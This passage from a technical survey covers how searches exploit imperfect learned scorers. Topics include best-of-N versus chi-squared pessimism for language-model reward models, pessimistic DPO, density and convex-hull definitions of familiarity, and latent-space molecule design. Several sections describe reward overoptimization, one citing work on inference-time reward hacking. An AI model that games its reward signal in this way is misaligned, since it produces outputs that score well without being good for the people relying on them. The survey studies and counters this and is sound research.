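Setting β = ε/√C_good makes the right-hand side 2√(C_good·ε²). The bound then depends on how well the reference distribution covers the good policy, and no longer on how well it covers the chosen policy.

Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For any algorithm and any C of at least 16 that the reference distribution allows, there is a problem with coverage at most C where the algorithm's regret is at least ¼√(C·ε²). With ε = 0.1 and C = 16, the best possible algorithm therefore has a worst-case regret between 0.1 and 0.8.

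Best-of-N has a weaker guarantee than the chi-squared method. A larger N makes the search more likely to draw a good reply, but also more likely to pick a bad one that the scorer overrates. On some problems the regret is at least about ε√N, so it grows with N. Even with the best N, the worst-case regret shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the chi-squared method's shrinks in proportion to ε. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an ε of 0.01 gives a worst-case regret of about 0.046 for best-of-N and 0.01 for the chi-squared method. Best-of-N does nearly as well if no reply is much more likely under the good policy than under the reference distribution.

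### Sampling from the chi-squared solution

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples approximately from the chi-squared solution without retraining the language model:

1. Draw N replies and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ for which the average of max{(r − λ)/β, 0} over these replies is 1.
3. Draw replies again and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, so that a reply with the highest possible score is always accepted.
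4. Return the first accepted reply. If none of the N draws is accepted, return one more draw without checking its score.

For example, suppose four equally common replies score 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the highest possible score is 1, and β is 0.2. The cut-off is then 0.4, and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The algorithm accepts the reply with a score of 0.6 one time in three and always accepts the one with a score of 1, so it returns the top reply three times in four. Raising β to 0.5 lowers the cut-off to −0.05, which gives even the worst reply a small chance of being returned.

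The number of draws the algorithm needs is roughly proportional to the highest possible score divided by β. Sampling from the reward tilt in the same way can take a number of draws that grows exponentially with that ratio. If the ratio is 20, the algorithm needs tens of draws, while sampling from the reward tilt can take hundreds of millions.

In Best-of-N, N sets both the amount of computation and the strength of the search. The chi-squared algorithm sets the strength separately, with β, so more draws never take its performance below the guaranteed level, though performance can still fall to that level from a higher one. Choosing the best β requires knowing ε and C_good, which a designer usually has to guess or tune.

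The experiments used mathematics questions from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, and chemistry questions from MMLU, all with answers that are either right or wrong. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the Phi-3-Mini language model without search. The first figure in each cell is for the chi-squared algorithm with the best β, and the second is for best-of-N with N = 8,192.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
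|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ArmoRM | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The chi-squared algorithm did better than best-of-N in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The clearest difference was on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-N did worse than the language model alone and the chi-squared algorithm did barely better. The setup also favoured the chi-squared algorithm, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but kept N fixed at a value large enough to cause overoptimization.

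They suggest that best-of-N did well because the answers were either right or wrong. The best policy then chooses evenly among the correct answers, and in theory, best-of-N with a suitable N is close to optimal. They expect their method to have a larger advantage on tasks with finer distinctions, such as judging whole proofs, but did not test this.

### Is the limit too cautious?

Yu and colleagues, who penalize each reply separately, consider the chi-squared method too cautious because it limits the whole distribution and so treats all unusual replies alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. The formula supports this criticism, since a reply's weight depends only on its score. A well-understood reply and a dubious one with the same score therefore get the same rise in probability. A penalty on each reply could distinguish them if it measured uncertainty well.

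Yu and colleagues also point out that Huang and colleagues' chi-squared method rarely beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Yu and colleagues' main experiments compare their penalty with ordinary best-of-N, not with the chi-squared method, so they do not show which of the two works better. The chi-squared method needs no extra network to estimate uncertainty, and its guarantee requires only a limit on the scorer's average squared error.

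*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) questions how Huang and colleagues measured success. Block also coauthored the papers by Huang and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues. People usually judge chatbot replies by comparing them in pairs, so the paper studies how often a method's reply beats one from the reference distribution. It also measures the scorer's error by how often the scorer gets such comparisons wrong. Doubling every score changes the squared error but doesn't affect these measures or best-of-N's choices.

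By these measures, best-of-N with a suitable N is optimal, and the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than the paper's own alternative. The two papers are consistent, because a method can win many comparisons by small margins and lose a few by large ones. A designer who cares about rare but serious mistakes therefore has reason to keep measuring average true value.

Best-of-N still overoptimizes if N is too large. Sriraman and Block's alternative penalizes a policy for any probability it gives a reply above M times that reply's reference probability. They prove that this method's performance does not decline as N grows. If the penalty were strong enough to rule out any excess, the best policy would be a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

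Another approach is to keep best-of-N but choose its strength more carefully. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which more optimization must eventually lower true reward. It also introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding the best setting before the decline. In the paper's experiments, HedgeTune did significantly better than standard best-of-N.

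### Pessimistic preference optimization

Researchers have also used chi-squared regularization to make DPO more cautious. The method's 2024 guarantee assumes that the reference model generated the pairs of replies, but often it did not. UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, contains replies from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. A small model trained on UltraFeedback starts from a reference distribution that may differ considerably from the data.

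*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, which doesn't need those probabilities. PEPO splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a language model on each part with a more cautious version of DPO. The models share most of their weights, which reduces the computing resources needed. PEPO then gives each reply a probability proportional to the lowest probability any of the models assigns it, after a correction for each prompt.

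If two models give one reply probabilities of 0.40 and 0.06, and both give another reply 0.20, the first has the higher average. But PEPO uses the lowest probability for each reply, so, ignoring that correction, it makes the second more than three times as likely as the first. To sample a reply, PEPO draws one from a single model and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives that reply, divided by the probability from the model that produced it. Sampling takes longer when the models disagree because PEPO rejects more replies.

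Barla and colleagues prove that, when the prompts and replies are few enough to list, PEPO performs comparably to any policy that the data cover well. Ordinary DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every policy under consideration. They also report that PEPO consistently improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and did well with a 34-billion-parameter model. Training the ensemble's models on separate data makes them less likely to share chance errors but, as with other ensembles, it would not correct a bias that they all learn.

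## Density models and what counts as inside the training data

The limits in the previous section require a reference distribution. A designer who has only a dataset can build one by fitting a *density model* p(x), which estimates how common each kind of candidate is in the data. The simplest way to use it is as a penalty on rare candidates. The search then maximizes

f̂(x) + λ ln p(x),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The result is the peak of the reward tilt with β = λ. In the two-group example from the start of the report, the best familiar candidate scores 3.3 and the best unfamiliar one scores 8.2. If p makes the familiar one 1,000 times as probable, their values of ln p differ by 6.9, so the search chooses the familiar one when λ is above 0.71.

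The designer has to guess λ, because ln p(x) measures how rare a candidate is, not how wrong the scorer may be about it. For the same reason, the regret bound for lower confidence bounds doesn't apply. A designer can avoid choosing λ by sampling from p(x | high value), the distribution of high-value candidates in the data.

### Conditioning by adaptive sampling

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, use a scorer that predicts a distribution of values for each candidate. Let S be the event that a candidate's value is at least γ. Bayes' rule gives

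p(x | S) = p(x) · P(S | x) / P(S),

where P(S | x) comes from the scorer and P(S) is its average over p. The search raises a candidate's probability by a factor of P(S | x)/P(S), which is at most 1/P(S). If the scorer reports no uncertainty, P(S | x) is either 0 or 1, and the method is the same as quantilization with q = P(S).

When γ is high, almost no draws from p reach it. Conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS) therefore raises the threshold gradually, using a second generative model q that starts as a copy of p:

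1. Draw candidates from q and score them.
2. Set γ to a high percentile of their scores, without ever lowering it.
3. Give each candidate the weight (p(x)/q(x)) · P(S | x).
4. Refit q to the weighted candidates and repeat.

The ratio p(x)/q(x) keeps the search close to the training data. If q now produces a candidate 50 times as often as p does, the ratio divides that candidate's weight by 50.

The method still depends on the scorer's uncertainty estimates. Suppose γ is 8.2 and the estimated standard deviation is 3 for every candidate. The unfamiliar candidate with a score of 8.2 then has a 50 percent chance of reaching γ, and the familiar one with a score of 3.3 has a 5 percent chance. The familiar one gets the higher probability if it is more than about ten times as common under p. If the estimated standard deviation is 1, the familiar one has to be about a million times as common.

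Brookes and colleagues tested CbAS on designing fluorescent proteins. They fitted a Gaussian process to real measurements and treated its predictions as the true values. They then trained scorers and a density model on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth. CbAS found brighter proteins than the seven other methods, and the proteins it scored highest were its brightest. The three methods without a density model found proteins with increasingly high scores, but the true values stayed low.

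In *Design by adaptive sampling*, Brookes and Listgarten (2018) criticized methods that rely on a fixed generative model because such a model may restrict the search unnecessarily. Their earlier method, DbAS, leaves out the ratio p(x)/q(x) and assumes that the scorer is unbiased. It was one of the three methods that failed on the proteins.

### Retraining the scorer as the search moves

CbAS keeps the same scorer throughout, although the search moves into a region that may contain little of the training data. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, retrain the scorer at each step and give each training example the weight

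w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

The examples most like the current candidates then count most.

For example, suppose the true values at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 3, 4 and 3, and the scorer is a straight line. If all four examples have equal weight, the line has a slope of 1, so the search keeps moving right. The line predicts 5 at x = 4, where the true value is 0 if the curve continues. If the search is between 2 and 3 and only those two examples have much weight, the slope becomes −1 and the search turns back.

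This correction uses the data less efficiently. The weighted dataset is worth about as much as an equally weighted one of size

nₑ = (Σw)²/Σw²,

which is roughly the number of examples divided by the coverage coefficient C from the previous section. If C is 100, then 17,000 examples are worth about 170. Fannjiang and Listgarten reduce this loss by raising each weight to the power 0.2, which brings the weights closer together.

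They tested the method on designing superconductors with a high critical temperature, the highest temperature at which a material superconducts. A model fitted to 21,263 real materials supplied the true values. The table shows results for three of the six search methods, without and then with retraining, based on the highest-scoring 20% of each method's candidates.

| Method | Median true temperature (K) | Share better than any training example | Correlation of score and true value |
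|---|---|---|---|
| CbAS | 51.5 → 76.4 | 0.11% → 3.78% | 0.05 → 0.56 |
| DbAS | 57.0 → 78.9 | 0.11% → 4.4% | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 → 71.4 | 0.05% → 1.60% | 0.92 → 0.65 |

Retraining raised the median for all six methods. With reward-weighted regression, the scorer became less accurate but the designs still improved, so accuracy on the chosen candidates is not enough to measure success. DbAS, which has no density model, had a higher median than CbAS both with and without retraining. With retraining, CbAS had a higher maximum than DbAS, 119.8 K against 111.6 K.

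The test also made density estimation unusually easy, because Fannjiang and Listgarten drew the training candidates from a multivariate normal distribution, which a simple density model can fit almost perfectly. Real designs rarely follow such a simple distribution.

### Generating a candidate from a desired value

CbAS searches for candidates with high values, while an *inverse model* learns to produce a candidate from a given value. Kumar and Levine (2019), in *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization*, train a network g(y, z) that takes a value y and a random code z and returns a candidate x. The code is needed because many candidates can have the same value. Training gives extra weight to high values, but less to values with very few examples.

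To find a better design than any in the data, the designer has to ask for a value y that the network has seldom or never seen. Kumar and Levine therefore train an ordinary scorer f̂ as a check. They search over y and z for the candidate with the highest f̂(g(y, z)), subject to two conditions:

- The scorer's prediction must be within a set distance of the requested value y.
- The density of the code z must be above a threshold.

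If the best recorded value is 10 and the designer asks for 15, a prediction of 14.8 might pass the check and a prediction of 11 would fail. The search covers only y and a fairly short code, so it has fewer ways to leave the training data than a search over every pixel or atom. But both networks learn from the same data, so they can agree on a wrong value.

Dao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *ROOT*, learn to turn poor designs into better ones. Offline datasets contain few good designs to learn from, so ROOT creates its own examples:

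1. Fit 800 Gaussian processes to the data, with different assumptions about smoothness and scale.
2. From designs in the dataset, take 100 gradient steps down each Gaussian process's mean prediction to get low-value designs, and 100 steps up to get high-value ones.
3. Train a diffusion model to turn the low-value designs into high-value ones.
4. Apply it to the 128 best designs in the dataset.

During training, the diffusion model learns from noisy points between a high-value design x₀ and a low-value design x_T. At step t of T, the average point is (1 − t/T)x₀ + (t/T)x_T, and the variance of the noise is (t/T)(1 − t/T). There is no noise at either end, so the model learns to transform one design into another instead of starting from pure noise.

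The table gives the true value of the best of 128 designs on four Design-Bench tasks.

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | TF Bind 8 | TF Bind 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in dataset | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.439 | 0.467 |
| Plain ascent | 0.293 | 0.860 | 0.985 | 0.638 |
| CbAS | 0.846 | 0.895 | 0.903 | 0.649 |
| Inverse model (Kumar and Levine) | 0.894 | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.630 |
| COMs | 0.882 | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.621 |
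| Ascent on a Gaussian process | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.770 | 0.654 |
| ROOT | 0.965 | 0.972 | 0.986 | 0.685 |

Like conservative objective models (COMs), CbAS and the inverse model prevent a very bad result on Ant but give up some of the improvement that plain ascent finds on TF Bind 8. ROOT does well on both tasks. On Ant, though, plain ascent on a Gaussian process does nearly as well, so ROOT's diffusion model adds little there.

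ROOT has no explicit penalty for leaving the data. It stays fairly close to the data because its training examples are a limited number of steps from real designs. When Dao and colleagues started those steps from the worst designs in the Ant dataset, ROOT's result fell to 0.545, below the score of the dataset's best design.

On three RNA design tasks, the average true value was 0.50 for plain ascent, 0.26 for CbAS, 0.18 for COMs and 0.94 for ROOT. The average for CbAS was nearly half below that of plain ascent, and the average for COMs was nearly two thirds below it.

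### The convex hull

All these methods need a definition of which candidates are like the data. One natural definition uses the *convex hull*, which contains every weighted average of the data points. In two dimensions, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. A scorer seems to interpolate inside the hull and extrapolate outside it.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that defining "inside the training data" as inside its convex hull excludes almost every new point when there are many dimensions. The paper cites a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. For large d, a new point is likely to lie inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d data points, which is about 10 trillion for 100 dimensions.

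They found the same problem with real images, even after a neural network had turned them into features. They used ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and picked some of its 512 features at random. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull of the training images.

| Dataset | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
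| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Data that vary in only a few ways can still have this problem. For example, you can locate a point on a circle by its angle alone, yet a new point on the circle always lies outside the polygon formed by the earlier ones. If the points go all the way around, the polygon also contains the centre, although no data point is near it. The hull can therefore exclude candidates close to the data and include ones far from it.

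In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replies that the hull should be drawn in a more compact representation of the features. He trained small networks to classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, then compressed the 128 features in each network's last hidden layer. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the network's accuracy. In this compressed form, almost all the test images were inside the hull of the training images, although they would not be in the original 128 dimensions.

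He also tested whether being inside the hull predicts accuracy. With 16 numbers, about half of the test images were inside, so he could compare them with those outside. Distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly. Once he accounted for distance, being inside the hull did not reliably predict accuracy. This evidence comes from small classifiers tested on ordinary images, though, and a search may find candidates that are close to the data in these features but that the scorer still badly overrates.

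Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, are more favourable to the convex hull. They conclude from 109 classification datasets that it helps assess how well a model generalizes. But they accept that it is useless when there are more dimensions than data points, and that a model may predict better just outside the hull than in a sparse region inside it.

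### How a change of coordinates reverses density

A designer could instead count a candidate as familiar if its density p(x) is high. The trouble is that density depends on how the designer describes the candidates. It is probability per unit of length or volume, so it changes when a new description stretches some regions more than others. If z is a new coordinate that increases with x, then

p(z) = p(x)/(dz/dx).

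Suppose a dataset contains cubes with side lengths x between 0 and 1, and the density of x is 2x. Cube A has a side of 0.2 and cube B has a side of 0.8. The designer could describe the same cubes by the area of a face, x², or by their volume, x³.

| Description | Density formula | Cube A | Cube B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length, x | 2x | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Area of a face, x² | 2x/2x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Volume, x³ | 2x/3x² = 2/(3x) | 3.33 | 0.83 |

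The same training data are four times as dense at B as at A when the designer describes cubes by side length, but four times as dense at A as at B when the designer uses volume. If the two cubes have equal scores and λ is 1, the density penalty gives a 1.39-point advantage to B with side lengths and to A with volumes.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this problem is general. For any positive density over a convex region, an invertible change of coordinates can give the points any densities that stay above some positive minimum. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution the same. A better density model would not help, because the proofs already assume a perfect one.

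A *ratio* of two densities does not have this problem, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor. The weights in CbAS and the limits on w(x) in the previous section are ratios, so in principle they do not depend on the coordinates. Sampling from p(x | S) also gives the same distribution of cubes under any description, but searching for the peak of p(x | S) may give different cubes under different descriptions.

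Sequences of letters have probabilities rather than densities, so stretching the coordinates is not an issue. But Le Lan and Dinh note that these probabilities still depend on arbitrary choices, such as how to divide text into units and which variants to treat as the same.

### Why typical points lie far from the densest one

In high dimensions, the densest point can be very unlike the data even when everyone agrees on the coordinates. Suppose a candidate consists of d independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density depends only on its distance r from the centre:

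p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) · exp(−r²/2).

The density of a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is highest at the centre, where the distance r is 0. But for a random sample, r² is the sum of d squared coordinates. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so r² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For large d, r is therefore close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 regardless of d.

In 100 dimensions, nearly all draws lie at a distance r between about 8 and 12 from the centre, and fewer than one in ten trillion lie within 5. Density falls as r grows, but the volume at radius r grows in proportion to r^(d−1), and the two effects balance near √d. The draws therefore form a thin shell around an almost empty middle. Researchers have also measured this pattern in the codes of a generative model of molecules.

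The same thing happens with sequences. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts. Most attempts produce a sequence with around ten tails. Each such sequence is far less probable than all heads, but there are vastly more of them.

Defining familiarity by the *typical set* allows for this. The typical set contains the candidates whose log density is close to the average log density of the data, so it excludes candidates whose density is too high as well as too low. In 100 dimensions, log density at the centre is 50 above the average, and its standard deviation is only about 7. A typicality test would therefore reject the centre, but a density penalty pulls the search towards it. Kumar and Levine's threshold on the density of the code z would also accept the centre.

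Typicality still depends on the coordinates. When the designer describes the cubes by the area of a face, every cube has a density of 1, so all of them are typical and the test cannot distinguish them.

### Image models that favour unfamiliar images

These problems also occur with trained models. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) gave higher likelihoods to SVHN images (photographs of house numbers) than to CIFAR-10 images. A density threshold low enough to accept most CIFAR-10 images would therefore have accepted most of the house numbers too.

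The shell suggests how this can happen. Suppose a model assigns a standard deviation of 1 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, and the foreign images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The model's log density is then higher for the foreign images than for its own samples, by 1,152 on average. The foreign images lie about 28 from the centre, while almost all of the model's own samples lie about 55 from it.

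Researchers have offered several explanations for the actual failures:

- **Low-level statistics.** Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the models learn simple properties of pixels instead of what the images show. They prove that the CIFAR-10 result would persist in one family of models whatever values training gave the parameters.
- **High dimensions.** Typical images may not be the densest ones. Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed a typicality test for this reason.
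- **Errors in the model.** The learned density may differ from the true one, especially far from the training images.
- **The choice of coordinates.** Le Lan and Dinh argue that pixel values are an arbitrary description, so even the true density need not match people's idea of an unusual image.
- **The test data.** *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) attributes misleading results with SVHN to a distribution mismatch.

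More than one of these may be correct. Better training would solve the problem if errors in the model were the only fault, but it would not fix a poor choice of coordinates.

Brookes and colleagues knew of these failures and reported seeing none with their protein models. Their search used the ratio p(x)/q(x), which avoids the coordinate problem but is still affected by errors in either model. A search also tests a density model harder than a different dataset does, because it can find candidates that both the scorer and the density model score too high.

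Le Lan and Dinh consider density ratios more promising for detecting unusual inputs. A density ratio compares p(x) with the density of a background distribution, which represents the unusual inputs one expects. Choosing the background is usually guesswork, but in a search the designer can use the candidates the search produces, as CbAS does with q.

### Choosing features by the scorer's errors

The same candidate can count as inside the training data under one definition and outside it under another. The table compares the centre of the 100-dimensional normal distribution with a new draw from it, given 1,000 earlier draws as training data.

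| Measure | Centre | New draw |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Inside | Outside |
| Log density, compared with the average | 50 higher | About average |
| Typical set | Outside | Inside |
| Distance to the nearest training point | About 8 | About 11 |

The new draw is outside the hull because it lies about 10 from the centre, while the furthest of the 1,000 training points reaches only about 3.2 in that direction. The training points have a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, so it would take around 10²³ of them for even one to reach 10.

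The useful definition depends on the scorer. If the true objective depends only on the first of the 100 numbers, the centre is an easy case, because the training data contain many values near 0 for that number. If the objective depends on the distance from the centre, the training data include only distances of about 8 to 12, and the scorer has to extrapolate to 0. The training candidates are the same in both cases, so their distribution alone cannot determine whether the scorer is reliable at the centre.

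A usable definition therefore needs features that reflect where the scorer makes mistakes. As with the distance penalties described earlier, a search can exploit any relevant property that the features leave out. If the features include many irrelevant properties, the search will reject good candidates for harmless differences. The scorer's own features are a natural place to start, and they worked for Bonnasse-Gahot's classifiers. But Miao and colleagues found that distance in a reward model's features can reveal exploitation for some models and not others.

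The designer can test a set of features by measuring the true values of some of the search's candidates, at a range of distances from the training data, and checking whether the scorer's errors grow with distance. Testing on held-out data is a poor substitute, because good results there may not carry over to the search's candidates, and they didn't for WingBench's failure classifiers.

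## Searching the latent space of a generative model

A designer can also stay near the data by searching the inputs of a generative model. The model's *decoder* turns a list of numbers, or *code*, into a candidate, and the space of all codes is its *latent space*. If every code produced a realistic candidate, the designer would not need to separately measure how closely candidates resemble the data. Most tests of this idea have involved molecules.

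### Encoding, searching and decoding

Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules*, used a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder turns a molecule x into a normal distribution of codes with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The decoder receives a random code z from this distribution and tries to reconstruct x. Training maximizes the average of

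ln p(x|z) − β KL(N(μ(x), σ²(x)) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, whose weight β is usually 1, pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, the *prior*. Because of the random noise, the decoder is trained on a small region around each code instead of a single point. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues hoped that this would fill the latent space with valid molecules.

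They trained a VAE with 196-number codes on about 250,000 drug-like molecules, written as strings of characters in a notation called SMILES. The search then had three steps:

1. Encode molecules with known values and fit a scorer to the codes.
2. Search for a code with a high score.
3. Decode it and check the resulting molecule.

The scorer was a Gaussian process fitted to 2,000 molecules, and the objective combined drug-likeness with ease of synthesis. The search started from molecules in the worst tenth of the data and found better molecules than random search or a genetic algorithm did.

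*Latent-space Bayesian optimization* repeats these steps, measuring each new candidate and refitting the scorer. *Towards best practices in low-dimensional semi-supervised latent Bayesian optimization* (2025), for example, applies it to antimicrobial peptides. A common rule for picking the next code is *expected improvement*, the average of max(0, f(z) − f\*) over the scorer's predictions, where f\* is the best value so far. This rule favours uncertain codes, so it is closer to optimism than to pessimism. Optimism makes sense when a measurement can correct the scorer, but the measurement is wasted if the code decodes to nonsense.

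The generator and the scorer also learn from different datasets. The generator may be trained on hundreds of thousands of molecules, and the scorer on measured values for only a few. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences*, warns that good coverage for the generator doesn't guarantee it for the scorer. A search can therefore find a molecule that is better than every measured one but no better than the best in the generator's training data.

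### Codes that no training example reached

A decoder produces an output for any list of numbers, including lists unlike any it received in training. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues picked 5,000 lists at random, and about 26 percent failed to yield a valid molecule in 1,000 attempts each. A second VAE, trained on molecules with fewer than nine heavy atoms, could decode 99.4 percent of similar molecules but only 1.4 percent of the larger drug-like ones.

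Gaps can occur even near the centre of the prior. Kalinin works out a case with two kinds of image, whose pixel values are a and −a. Suppose the encoder gives them one-dimensional codes from normal distributions with means 0.9 and −0.9 and variance 0.19. The decoder with the lowest average squared error is then

a · tanh(z/0.21).

At z = 0.9 this is almost exactly a, but at z = 0 it is the average of the two images, which is not in the data. The encoded images are only about a quarter as dense at z = 0 as at z = 0.9, while the prior is 1.5 times as dense at z = 0. A search that measured familiarity by the prior's density would therefore favour the average image.

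In *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*, Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2017) tested whether invalid molecules come from codes far from the data. They added noise to the codes of training molecules and decoded each code 500 times. The share of valid molecules fell as the noise grew, and was lowest for codes that Bayesian optimization had picked. Far from the data, the decoder often produced methane, perhaps because methane in SMILES is a single C, the most common character.

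Their remedy was a classifier that estimates the probability that a code is usable. They counted a code as usable if more than 20 percent of its decodings were valid molecules above a minimum string length. The search then maximized expected improvement multiplied by the classifier's estimate. The share of codes that decoded to such molecules rose from under 5 percent to over 80 percent.

The constraint also improved the molecules' scores. Without it, the average new molecule ranked at the 36th percentile of the training data on an objective based on oil solubility, and at the 14th and 11th percentiles on two objectives based on drug-likeness. With it, the average new molecule ranked at the 92nd, 72nd and 79th percentiles.

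But the number of different new molecules rose only slightly, so the search may have produced many repeats. The search's best molecules reached the 100th percentile on the solubility objective in every run and passed the 90th on the other two objectives. This is good evidence that the search can get near the top of the data, but weaker evidence that it can go far beyond the data. The classifier's examples of usable codes came from encoded training molecules and its unusable ones from random codes, so it may also reject unfamiliar codes that would have decoded well.

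### Codes that do not match their molecules

The decoder gives a probability to each possible character and then samples, so one code can decode to several molecules with different values. A scorer fitted to codes has to treat these differences as noise or overfit them. A search can avoid this by always taking the most likely molecule for each code, but this loses some variety.

Another mismatch arises when decoding a code and encoding the result gives a different code. Suppose the search picks a code of 3.0, but the encoder assigns the decoded molecule a code of 1.2. The scorer then learns the molecule's value at 3.0, although similar molecules lie around 1.2. Boyar and Takeuchi (2023), in *Latent Space Bayesian Optimization with Latent Data Augmentation for Enhanced Exploration*, found that this gap tends to be larger where the prior density is low. In a two-dimensional model of handwritten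 digits, repeated decoding and encoding moved many codes towards the centre.

Storing the value at the new code doesn't fully solve the problem, because the scorer learns nothing about the code that had looked promising. Boyar and Takeuchi instead retrain the VAE on extra codes from promising regions, penalizing the mismatch there, and restrict the search to codes that return to the same place. The retraining enlarges the region the search can explore, and they report better results on images and molecules. It can make the codes more consistent but doesn't ensure that the molecules are good.

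### Valid molecules that exploit a crude score

Some decoders produce only valid molecules, but these can still be useless. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues noticed that their molecules sometimes contained groups of atoms that chemists avoid because they are unstable or hard to make. Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021), in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, measured how often this happens when a search optimizes a crude objective.

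The objective was *penalized logP*, which rewards molecules that dissolve more readily in oil than in water and penalizes those that are hard to synthesize or have large rings. It is a popular benchmark, but Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato point out that drug designers want logP within a certain range, not as high as possible. Even a search that computes the score without error can therefore exploit this objective.

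Notin and colleagues try to keep the search away from codes that the decoder hasn't learned to handle. They run the decoder many times with different parts of its network switched off, which gives several probability distributions over molecules. The uncertainty of a code is

M(z) = H(average distribution) − average of H(each distribution),

where the entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. If two versions of the decoder are each certain of a different molecule, M is ln 2, or 0.69. If both give the same two molecules equal probability, M is 0, because the versions agree even though the result is random. M therefore measures epistemic uncertainty. The search can subtract a multiple of M from the objective or reject codes where M is above a threshold, such as the 99th percentile for the training data.

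They tested the threshold on a VAE that decodes only to valid molecules. They also tried rejecting codes with low prior density. They judged quality with filters that remove molecules likely to be unstable, reactive or hard to synthesize.

| Limit on the search | Best score | Share of top ten passing the filters | Best score among those passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 1% | 1.2 |
| Prior density | 3.0 | 82% | 3.0 |
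| Decoder uncertainty | 8.4 | 89% | 7.7 |

Without a limit, the search found very high scores but almost no acceptable molecules. Limiting the prior density removed most of the bad molecules, but also much of the achievable improvement. The uncertainty limit removed more of the bad molecules and kept more of the improvement, probably because the decoder still works in some regions where the prior density is low.

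Another experiment used a VAE that can produce invalid strings and let each number in the latent code range over wider and wider bounds. The table shows the results without and then with the uncertainty threshold.

| Search bound | Best score | Valid decodings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 → 4.5 | 22% → 33% |
| 10 | 3.9 → 6.6 | 1% → 11% |
| 15 | 10.3 → 27.6 | 1% → 5% |

The threshold helped at every bound, although most decodings were still invalid. The best score, 27.6, should be treated with caution because these results count valid strings without applying the quality filters, and in the other experiment molecules scoring above 20 almost always failed those filters. The penalty lets a search leave the region of the training data wherever the decoder seems reliable, so it can reach molecules with higher scores than those in the data. But it does not account for errors in the scorer or faults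 in the objective. Notin and colleagues suggest adding the scorer's uncertainty in future work.

### Boxes, shells and trust regions

Most latent searches limit each number in the code to a range such as −δ to δ, which makes the search region a box. Draws from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions lie in a thin shell about √d from the centre. Moss, Ober and Diethe (2025), in *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS*, encoded 5,000 training molecules with a 128-dimensional VAE and found 95 percent of the codes in a shell only 0.06 thick. A shell containing 95 percent of draws from the prior would have to be about 2.8 thick.

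A box cannot match the shape of such a shell. If δ is √3, random codes from the box lie about √d from the centre, the same distance as the prior's shell. But searches tend to pick codes at the edge of the box, as Fan, Doumont and colleagues (2026) note in *Search at the Cost of Sampling*. In 128 dimensions, the corners of this box are 19.6 from the centre, while the shell is at 11.3. Codes far from the shell often decode to invalid or poor designs, which the computer models used for screening may still rate highly.

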